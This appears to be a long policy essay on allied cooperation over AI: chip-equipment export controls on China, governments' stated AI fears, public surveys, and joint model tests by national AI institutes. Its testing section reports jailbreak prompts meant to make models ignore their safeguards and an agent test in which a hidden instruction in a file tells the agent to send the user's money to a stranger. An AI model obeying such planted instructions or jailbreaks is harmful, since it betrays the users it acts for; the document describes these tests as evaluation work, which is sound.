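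In terms of the earlier three-ally example, Washington relied more on coercion than on compensation. It did not pay the Netherlands for ASML's lost sales, but it offered an exemption from American licensing, which was valuable only because Washington had imposed the licensing requirements. This reliance on coercion may be why extending the arrangement has taken repeated pressure.

### What the sales figures show

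The Japanese rules took effect almost ten months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. The Dutch government also let ASML ship some restricted machines until the end of 2023. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile lithography machines, chips and chemicals.

ASML reported that China accounted for 14% of its machine sales in 2022, 29% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The company expected China to provide about 20% of its total revenue in 2026. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the financial year ending March 2023 to 44% the next year, and was still about 40% the year after.

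These figures show that the controls left a great deal of trade untouched, but not that all of it was evasion or even stockpiling. China's share of ASML's sales peaked in 2024, after the main Dutch rules had taken effect, and most of the machines China bought were older models that were still legal to sell there. ASML had previously been able to fill less than half of its Chinese orders, so in 2023 it was partly working through a backlog. Other customers had also delayed orders, which by itself raised China's share.

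Some of these legal sales did weaken the controls. SMIC imported DUV machines and used them to make 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, well beyond the 16-nanometre threshold in the American rules. Engineers can do this by printing one layer in several steps, though the process is slower and more of the chips are faulty. The formula in the Wassenaar list rates each machine by what it can print in a single step, so it does not account for this technique.

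Sales figures are weaker evidence of why a government acted. Suppose one government fears China but needs ten months to draft a rule and consult its industry, while another does not fear China and stalls for ten months to help its exporters. Chinese firms would stockpile equally in both cases. A drop in sales would be just as ambiguous, because it could result from stricter licensing, earlier stockpiling or strong demand elsewhere.

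Internal licensing records would be better evidence of whether the Dutch acted under US pressure or out of shared fear. US pressure would not easily explain Dutch refusals of licences that Washington was willing to grant. Shared fear would look less important if the Dutch had approved every licence Washington would tolerate. Governments seldom publish such decisions, and CSIS notes that the Dutch could switch from judging applications case by case to refusing nearly all of them without announcing it.

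### Chinese retaliation

China can punish America's allies in ways that the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, which manufacturers need for electronics and batteries. It can also withhold approval for mergers or sanction individual firms. On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced licensing requirements for gallium and germanium exports, but the Dutch and Japanese rules still took effect on schedule.

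Chinese threats may still have discouraged further controls. In 2024 China warned that it would retaliate if Japan tightened its chip controls again, and Toyota worried about losing access to Chinese minerals. The Japanese government therefore had to consider its carmakers as well as its chip-equipment firms, although the controls didn't cover anything the carmakers sold.

The Netherlands faced much harsher retaliation over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its management would move technology and production to China. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Court documents showed that American officials had told the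 Dutch months earlier that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from American restrictions.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries soon warned that they might have to stop production. China relaxed the ban in November, after a trade truce with the United States. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, but the court's decision stayed in place.

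The Dutch minister retreated at least partly because the chips mattered far beyond the Netherlands. But the government kept its lithography controls, and in 2026 it accepted the EU's extension of common controls to more EUV equipment. It may have become more cautious about acting against Chinese companies at home without becoming any more willing to sell them advanced machines.

China's dispute with Japan was about Taiwan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force under its own law. China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and other buyers who might strengthen it. Takaichi did not withdraw her remarks, and her party won a large majority in February.

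Chinese pressure seems to have hardened Japan's general policy towards China more than weakened it. However, voters had many reasons to support Takaichi, and the dispute does not show what Japan would do if China retaliated specifically over chip-making machines.

Companies may also face conflicting laws. In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial rules. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and perhaps Chinese ones for refusing. Chinese officials could use the threat of penalties to make the Dutch government resist Washington. But the threat also gives the Dutch a reason to want a common European position, since China would find it harder to punish the whole EU.

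### Harder than COCOM?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that export controls on China will be harder to sustain than COCOM's were. They concede that the United States and its close allies again make most of the critical technology, which helps the controls, but they think conditions are worse in three other respects.

The first is threat perception. The Soviet Union was a nearby danger to most of COCOM's members, whereas China is a nearby danger to Japan but not to the Netherlands or Germany. NATO has become more concerned about China, but mostly because China supports Russia. South Korea and Taiwan are close enough to fear China, but they also worry about provoking it or being drawn into a war.

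Trade dependence is the second difference from COCOM. COCOM's members traded little with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Allied firms therefore lose more when their governments restrict sales, and China has more ways to retaliate.

The third is institutions. COCOM's decisions applied to every member at once, but American officials now bargain with each government separately, so the rules differ and take effect at different times. No ally has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so only the United States can keep applying its controls to technology as it crosses several borders.

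The strongest reply is that lithography controls need far fewer partners than COCOM, which had to coordinate many countries across a wide range of industrial goods. The Dutch and Japanese governments control nearly all advanced lithography machines. CSIS reported in 2023 that machines from SMEE, China's leading producer, were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. A small group can also adopt new rules without waiting for a reluctant majority.

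Trade dependence may also matter less for a company whose products are scarce. ASML's total sales grew from about €28 billion in 2024 to almost €33 billion in 2025, even as China's share fell, because chipmakers elsewhere bought more machines. Because of strong demand for AI chips, the controls cost the Netherlands less than an average trade figure would suggest, though this could change if demand weakened. Even in 2026, the MATCH Act put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

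Two former American officials, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, go further and propose a formal successor to COCOM. They note how quickly democracies coordinated controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A common institution could reduce the delays that let Chinese firms stockpile. Lind and Mastanduno reply that a formal regime would force countries to choose between the United States and China, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. They also fear that Washington would use it for broader aims, such as punishing human rights abuses, and so lose support for the narrow controls its allies agree on.

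So far, the narrow controls have lasted. The Netherlands has refused to allow EUV sales to China since 2019, through several changes of government and despite China's importance to ASML. The allies have had more trouble with each extension, from EUV to immersion machines, then to older models and now to servicing. Lind and Mastanduno predicted that controls would keep expanding and that Washington would rely more on extraterritorial rules to enforce them. The MATCH Act fits that prediction closely, though the Dutch could still decide to match American policy again so that they can keep issuing the licences themselves.

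## Surveys and official assessments: what each ally says it fears

The Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines are weak evidence of what either government feared. Official statements and opinion surveys are more direct evidence, though officials often have reasons to exaggerate a danger or play it down. On this evidence, allied governments name much the same AI dangers but rank them differently, and they disagree about whether an international agreement is needed to address them. They differ most over dependence on foreign suppliers, because the main supplier is the United States.

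### Six allies and four dangers

The five countries and the EU in this table all signed the Seoul statement on misuse and loss of control. The table lists what each has also said or done on its own.

| | A rival's military use of AI | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Loss of human control | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2026: China is the most capable competitor, and AI helps to design weapons and choose targets | March 2026: AI will probably speed up cyber attacks | March 2026: humans must stay in control of AI | July 2025: chip-making should return to America |
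| United Kingdom | December 2026: AI is accelerating conflict | October 2026: terrorists already exploit AI | November 2026: AI could outrun human oversight | 2025: the dominance of global technology companies is a chronic risk |
| European Union | October 2023: AI is a priority for risk assessment, partly because armies could use it | July 2025: developers should assess chemical, biological and cyber misuse | July 2025: developers should assess this too | October 2025: AI strategy should strengthen technological sovereignty |
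| Japan | July 2025: China is preparing for "intelligentised" warfare | September 2024: testers should check for high-risk uses | May 2024: Seoul statement | December 2022: chips and cloud software are critical supplies |
| South Korea | January 2024: North Korean hackers use AI to look for targets | November 2024: part of its AI institute's mandate | November 2024: part of its AI institute's mandate | August 2025: five teams chosen to build Korean models |
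| Canada | October 2024: China is the most active state cyber threat, and AI amplifies such threats | October 2024: AI makes cybercrime easier | May 2024: Seoul statement | December 2024: up to C$2 billion for computing at home |

The EU's entries in the table come from the European Commission's list of critical technologies, its code of practice for general-purpose AI and its AI strategy. Japan's come from a defence white paper, its AI institute's guide for testers and its economic security law. Canada's come mostly from its cyber security agency. Many of these documents are more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to how afraid the Japanese and Canadian governments are today.

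Some of the differences also reflect which office wrote the document, because intelligence services look for enemies and economic ministries look for shortages. The EU says little about hostile armies because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

The allies agree most on misuse, especially cyber attacks, perhaps because these have already happened. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that attackers had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). A month later two British ministers warned companies that new models could find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). In October the head of MI5, Britain's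 domestic intelligence service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026).

The allies differ more over which rivals they fear. In her remarks on AI, Gabbard mentions only one competitor, China. The MI5 chief spoke of China too, but Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) gives Iran and Russia as its examples of hostile states. South Korea worries most about North Korea.

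### Washington and London on loss of control

Gabbard told the senators it was "critical to ensure that humans remain in control" of AI and mentioned machines that might act autonomously against American interests. A British minister could have expressed the same concern, but Gabbard gave it one sentence, after discussing migration, drug cartels, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. She then turned to China's aim of becoming the world leader in AI by 2030.

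The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke mainly about loss of control when he appeared before a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. He warned of AI that improves itself without human direction, and proposed four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

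The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), however, reported in October that President Trump had rejected such cooperation. Burnham's plan would require it, because China belongs to the G20. At home, Trump preferred a voluntary accord with six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

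So the two governments could give the same answer when asked whether loss of control is dangerous and still be unable to agree on a rule. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, explained the British position on 5 December: "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (ABC News, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). A government that accepts this weakest-link argument will want every country with frontier developers to take part, including rivals, but a government that mainly fears losing a race to one of those rivals will not.

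### How firm the British fear is

Britain's position changed quickly. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition already treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. In March another minister, Narayan (2026), in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, said only that many experts took loss of control seriously. According to Defence Online (2026), the risks the government added to the register in July included interference in British democracy and several cyber threats.

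That summer, when Burnham was about to become prime minister, the journalist Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. By September he had acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). By the end of November he was setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he planned to chair.

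Burnham said new evidence had changed the government's posture. He cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, conversations with the heads of AI companies, and a rise in cyber attacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is roughly what the theory of shared evidence predicts, since the government raised its estimate of the danger after its own testers warned it. But some of the increase in reports may have come from organisations having just learned to look for such attacks.

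The institute was more cautious than the politicians and spies who repeated its warning. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but remained "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). It was also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement. Burnham told MPs that this prospect seemed to have come much closer, and the MI6 chief called it "imminent" six days after the date of the letter. Allies who heard only the speeches would overestimate how sure Britain's experts were.

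Officials also have incentives to emphasise some dangers and play down others. A country about to chair the G20 benefits if other governments think its chosen subject is urgent. The latest British budget gave another £500 million to AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, so the agencies that warn of AI dangers may also receive money to deal with them. American officials have a reason to play down dangers that might justify rules on American companies, and to emphasise the threat from China, which helps to justify spending and export controls. The gap between the two governments' statements is therefore probably wider than the gap between their experts' beliefs, though these incentives don't prove that anyone is insincere.

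### When the danger is an ally

For most of these governments, dependence on foreign suppliers largely means dependence on the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that Europeans were alarmed when Washington temporarily limited access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Neither is an official source, but the British government had already covered the subject in its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in a chapter on the dominance of global technology companies.

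The United States also fears depending on foreign suppliers, in its case for chips from Asia, and is responding by making more at home. But it cannot share its allies' fear of American control. More evidence about AI's dangers would not close this gap, because the allies are worried about American decisions rather than how the technology behaves.

Allies' distrust of American suppliers could strengthen or weaken a shared safety regime. Chatham House wants Britain to pool technology with other middle powers and counts the AI Security Institute as a source of international standing. Distrustful allies might likewise fund joint testing of American models. But they might also decide they need their own frontier developers, and regulate them lightly to help them catch up.

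### What the institutes' new names prove

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast the technology was moving (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse.

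The new name exaggerated the change in Britain's priorities by suggesting a turn from accidents to enemies. Britain dropped some social harms and gave crime more weight, but it kept the subject that "safety" had seemed to cover. In a letter about the institute, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come not only from people who misuse models but "from the models themselves". The institute was still researching loss of control in March 2026, and its letter that November was mostly about that risk.

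In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce changed the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute as well as its name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new mandate gave priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to weaknesses in foreign models. The department also told the center to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments, which could include the allies it tests models with. The mandate is better evidence of priorities than the name because staff have to answer for it. But loss of control still appeared in official American language nine months later, in Gabbard's testimony.

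Budgets, staff numbers and a list of completed tests would be better evidence than either. If an institute kept the same testers working on the same dangers, its partners would lose little from a change of name. The Network also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", a phrase that members with different fears can all accept.

### What the public fears

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is the largest recent comparison of public worry about AI, covering 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and used separate American data. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was 50% in the United States,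 among the highest of the countries surveyed, and 16% in South Korea, the lowest.

These figures are a poor guide to official policy, at least in the United States and South Korea. The US government relies on voluntary commitments even though Americans are among the most worried. South Korea, whose public is the least worried, put loss of control in its AI institute's founding mandate.

The wording of the question may partly explain this. "Daily life" brings to mind jobs, schoolwork and customer service more than biological weapons. Someone who dislikes chatbots and someone who expects a catastrophe would both choose "more concerned".

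American opinion has since shifted in different directions across age groups. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 52% in 2025 and 47% in June 2026.

Ipsos (2026) asks about nervousness and excitement separately. Across 32 countries, an average of 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited, so at least 8% were both. Ipsos found that attitudes had changed little in the three years since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared; official British language changed more than that in nine months.

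In another 2026 poll, the British research firm Public First asked people to rank AI against other problems. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United States. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. AI ranked above geopolitical rivalry, whereas American officials tend to discuss AI as part of the rivalry with China.

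A common regime also requires people to trust other countries' regulators. In Pew's 2025 survey, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 53% trusted the EU, but 48% had little or no trust in the United States and 60% had little or no trust in China (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Americans were almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own government to do it. A minister might therefore struggle to defend to voters a proposal to accept American tests in place of domestic ones, though people who distrust a government may still trust its scientists.

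The same survey included an open question about which country posed the greatest threat to the respondent's own. In the United States, 42% named China. In Canada, 59% named the United States, far more than named China, and 55% also named the United States as their country's most important ally. The interviews took place when Trump was threatening Canada with tariffs and talking of annexation, so the Canadian figure may have fallen since, but it shows how quickly a public can come to see its main ally as a threat.

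None of these polls measured what people would give up for safety. Even if a poll found that 80% of a country's citizens were worried, we wouldn't know whether they would accept more expensive services, fewer jobs at a national AI company or a year's wait for a better model. Answers to questions about such trade-offs would be much better evidence of whether a government could keep its promises to its partners.

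### The International AI Safety Report

Joint scientific assessment is meant to narrow differences by giving every government the same facts. The main attempt is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. The EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The writers had full control over the content. Unlike the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports, the text does not need line-by-line approval from governments, so a government can back the report without accepting any particular finding.

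The writers agreed that models had become better at working autonomously but still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. They judged existing safety practices insufficient, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and pointed to early findings that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. They reported that research was divided about how far automation would go, although early evidence suggested less demand for beginners in creative work and no fall in overall employment.

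Experts also remained divided about how likely a loss of control is, and this kind of disagreement blocked the strict rule in the three-ally example. Two governments could therefore both endorse the report and still disagree about whether to delay a model. The report also makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. That makes it easier for governments to support but leaves them to argue about policy themselves.

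Some evidence suggests that the reports affect what governments say. Kyle cited the first edition when he told Parliament that models themselves might be dangerous. But the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition, and its intelligence agencies still named loss of control as a risk a month later. Burnham credited his change of mind to his own institute and the AI companies, not the international report. Governments seem to learn more from experts they employ than from the reports, which is a reason to have several national institutes compare their results.

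Scientists find it easier to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a second joint document, treats assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. A government can support such research whether it thinks the danger is large or small, because it expects the results to support its view.

An annual report also dates quickly. Bengio's team issued two short updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too fast to wait for the next edition. By the end of November 2026, the British institute was telling Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods had "significant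 limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

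## Joint model tests by allied AI institutes

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network published three joint tests of AI models. The tests show that institutes in different countries can get nearly the same score from the same model if they agree closely on the method. But members have not agreed on how much danger a given score implies or how much danger is acceptable, and there is little evidence that joint testing has made their governments' threat perceptions more similar.

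### How the Network began and changed

Ten government institutes or offices launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. These members are from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, set four aims: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, sharing guidance, and including countries at every level of development. The guidance could, where appropriate, cover "interpreting tests of advanced systems".

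Members dropped "safety" from the network's name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the new name as part of a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain also became Network Coordinator, a role that helps shape the members' work but has no announced power over them.

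Members give different reasons for taking part. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The American institute, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Both countries can use the same test methods for these purposes, but the difference may matter when they have to decide what to do about a result.

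### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. The institutes used public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about short passages, including some that the passages do not answer. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it performed much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The institutes knew that leading models already scored near the top of some of these benchmarks, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

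On the maths problems, Singapore initially reported a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. Their experts compared code and transcripts and found two causes for the gap. The institutes had set different limits on reply length, and their software picked out the final answer differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

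The reading test produced a larger gap, this time without any mistake. The institutes had deliberately given the model different prompts to see how much the wording affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

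The score, called F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The British and American figures have margins of error of less than half a point, so chance does not explain the 9.4-point gap. But the Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### How a prompt could start a dispute

Suppose the same three scores came from a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, where a high score is bad, and the allies had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80. This model would need the safeguards under the American method but not under the British or Singaporean methods, even though all three institutes had run the test correctly.

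The developer would prefer the British result. A government that feared terrorists would defend the American one, because a terrorist might spend weeks improving his prompts. A government that feared losing a race to China might call the American method unrealistic and suspect an ally of using it to delay a competitor. COCOM's European members had similar suspicions when American officials delayed European firms' sales. More testing would not settle this argument, because each institute could reproduce its own score.

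The allies could avoid some of the trouble by agreeing on the prompt before they saw any results. They would still have to decide whether to measure what a typical user gets from a model or what a determined expert could get, and that choice depends on whom they fear.

### Ten languages

For the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, members left most of the testing to Singapore's institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the larger part of the exercise, a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and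 Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Staff at the institutes read the replies and marked them as acceptable or not.

On average, evaluators accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, especially against prompts designed to bypass them. In Japan's tests, such prompts worked on one of the models 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

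Another AI model also graded the replies, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. A common reason was that the AI grader often accepted replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway, whereas people rejected them. An institute that relied on automated grading could therefore rate the same model as safer than one that used human markers.

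Human markers also disagreed with each other. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar replies in English and French, but only the French marker thought the reply was detailed enough to act on. Canada's testers objected to a prompt that used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether models respect copyright, because the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Testers in a country with a longer copyright term could reasonably reject a reply that Canada's testers would accept.

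These disagreements were a minor part of the results. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. But the copyright case is harder to fix than a badly worded prompt, because the institutes cannot change their countries' laws.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved them time afterwards. Singapore AISI's version of the same summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns against treating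 the results as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release".

### Agents

The last published exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI models that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. Every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. It gave two models 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. In one type of task, the user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it did the harmless part and ignored the hidden instruction. One model passed an average of about 46% of all tasks and the other about 23%. These rates were much lower than those in the language exercise,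 but the two exercises are only roughly comparable because they used different models and tasks.

Even when allies share test results, a government that reads only the pass rate could misinterpret it. On tasks about private information, the weaker model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers suspected that the model was less competent in Farsi rather than more careful, because it often failed to use its tools at all. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

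The report also contains small discrepancies. The stronger model's pass rate in English is 60% in France's section and 57% in Canada's. The two institutes may have differed in how they treated replies that were impossible to mark.

Britain again led the hacking tests, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 puzzles. Under standard settings, the models solved about 68% and 57% of the Intercode puzzles but only about 11% and 8% of those in Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else the testers varied. Two governments that chose different benchmarks could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same model was fairly good or poor at hacking.

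Prompts mattered less than in the pilot. Neither changing the instructions nor removing one of the main programming tools had a statistically significant effect on how many puzzles the agents solved. When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, for example, the agents often ran Python through another tool. These results are mildly reassuring, but the testers tried only two variations of each kind on two models.

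Technical faults were a bigger problem. The testers found signs of them, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. Faults like these can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

The report also contradicts itself about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F. The summary at the end swaps the two models, and so does the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account for general readers. The error is harmless here, but a similar one in a report on a more dangerous model could mislead ministers, few of whom would read past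 the summary.

### Who ran the models

Members did not share the work of the joint exercises equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the published reports. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the main tests. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and Canada analysed several languages. The records may be incomplete, and they do not show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

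An institute that only grades model responses generated on another country's computers cannot easily check whether the test was sound, which affects how persuasive the results are at home. Andy Burnham received his warning from Britain's own institute, but a Kenyan or Canadian minister who received a similar warning from a joint test would have to trust the British or Singaporean staff who ran it. Institutes also have unequal access to the models.

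The United States helped to lead the pilot, contributed only to the analysis of hacking in February 2025, and was absent from the agent exercise. But it remained in the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those at the Network's Vancouver meeting in July 2025, and the United States hosted the San Diego meeting that December. The agent exercise also used an American version of Cybench. This fits the earlier argument that test methods are close to best-shot goods, since the other members could use American code without American testers. This arrangement depends on the United States continuing to publish its code.

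Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by October 2026. Members may have run others without publishing them, but the public record of joint testing covers less than a year.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. This is deeper cooperation than a common declaration. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between governments that pursue the same goals separately, as the Seoul signatories do, and governments that do the work together, and gives American and British joint testing as an example of the latter.

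They also point out that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve secrets that a partner could leak. They are writing about cooperation between rivals, but the same worry may explain why two countries with very close intelligence ties tested unreleased models together while the ten-member Network used milder tests. None of the Network's three exercises measured whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control, the severe dangers that the Seoul signatories named and over which disagreement would matter most.

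### What members agreed on

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus and several open questions that members published after the San Diego meeting. Members agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and check the results for faults. They also agreed that testers should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, take account of different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

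Members also agreed that the purpose of a test should determine whether testers measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use. Both the American and British prompts in the pilot would be legitimate under this principle, as long as the testers explained their choice. In the imagined dispute over a threshold of 80, officials would then understand why the scores differed, but they would still have to decide which score to use.

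Members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how the skill a test measures could lead to real harm. They also did not settle what testers should study first, how much testers should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

The best-practice document of July 2026 turns part of this consensus into advice. UK AISI describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring rules comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and keep logs that help testers find faults. It addresses most of the problems in the joint exercises, but leaves out the interpretation of results, which was among the founders' aims in 2024.

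Individual members have begun to answer some of the open questions. France's institute advises testers with limited resources to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If several governments answered these two questions together before a test, they would have something close to Mengesha's if-then plans, and each would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome score afterwards. The Network plans further guidance, mainly on agents.

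### Scores and acceptable risk

Suppose two governments agree that a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in a test about biological weapons. One thinks terrorists mainly lack knowledge, so the model doubles the yearly chance of an attack. The other thinks the difficult part is getting the materials, so the model hardly changes the risk. Even if both accepted that the chance had doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one might think the model's medical benefits were worth the risk and the other might not.

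Governments have to agree on a model's test score, what it implies about real harm, and how much harm they will risk. The Network has made good progress on scores. It has not settled the use of risk models, and none of its joint exercises tried to set an acceptable level of risk. Scientists can help link scores to harm, but how much risk to accept is a political decision.

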